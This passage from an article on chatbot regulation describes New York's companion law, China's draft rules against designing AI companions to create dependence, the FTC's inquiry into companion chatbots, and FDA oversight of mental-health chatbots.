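New York's companion law took effect in November 2025. It requires a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026), a reminder every three hours that the user is talking to AI. Like California's reminder, this one will rarely reach anyone who uses a coach for a few minutes a day.

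In December 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, took a more direct approach to dependence by publishing draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and emotional communication. The draft would bar providers from making it a design goal to replace users' social contact or make them dependent. Providers would also have to assess users' dependence, remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave a conversation without obstruction. Providers need to check these points against the version in force. Assessing dependence could involve reading a great deal of private conversation, which would seriously intrude on users' privacy.

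In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm and how they make money from engagement. These are the right questions to ask the seller of a health-coaching chatbot, but an inquiry alone doesn't require anyone to run a trial.

The Food and Drug Administration's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. The agency's role depends largely on what the seller claims. A chatbot that claims to treat depression is likely to count as a medical device, and the agency can ask for evidence that it works. A low-risk product that promises only to help people relax or live more healthily generally doesn't face that scrutiny. Two companies could sell almost the same friendly coach, and only the one that claimed to treat depression would have to show that its product works.
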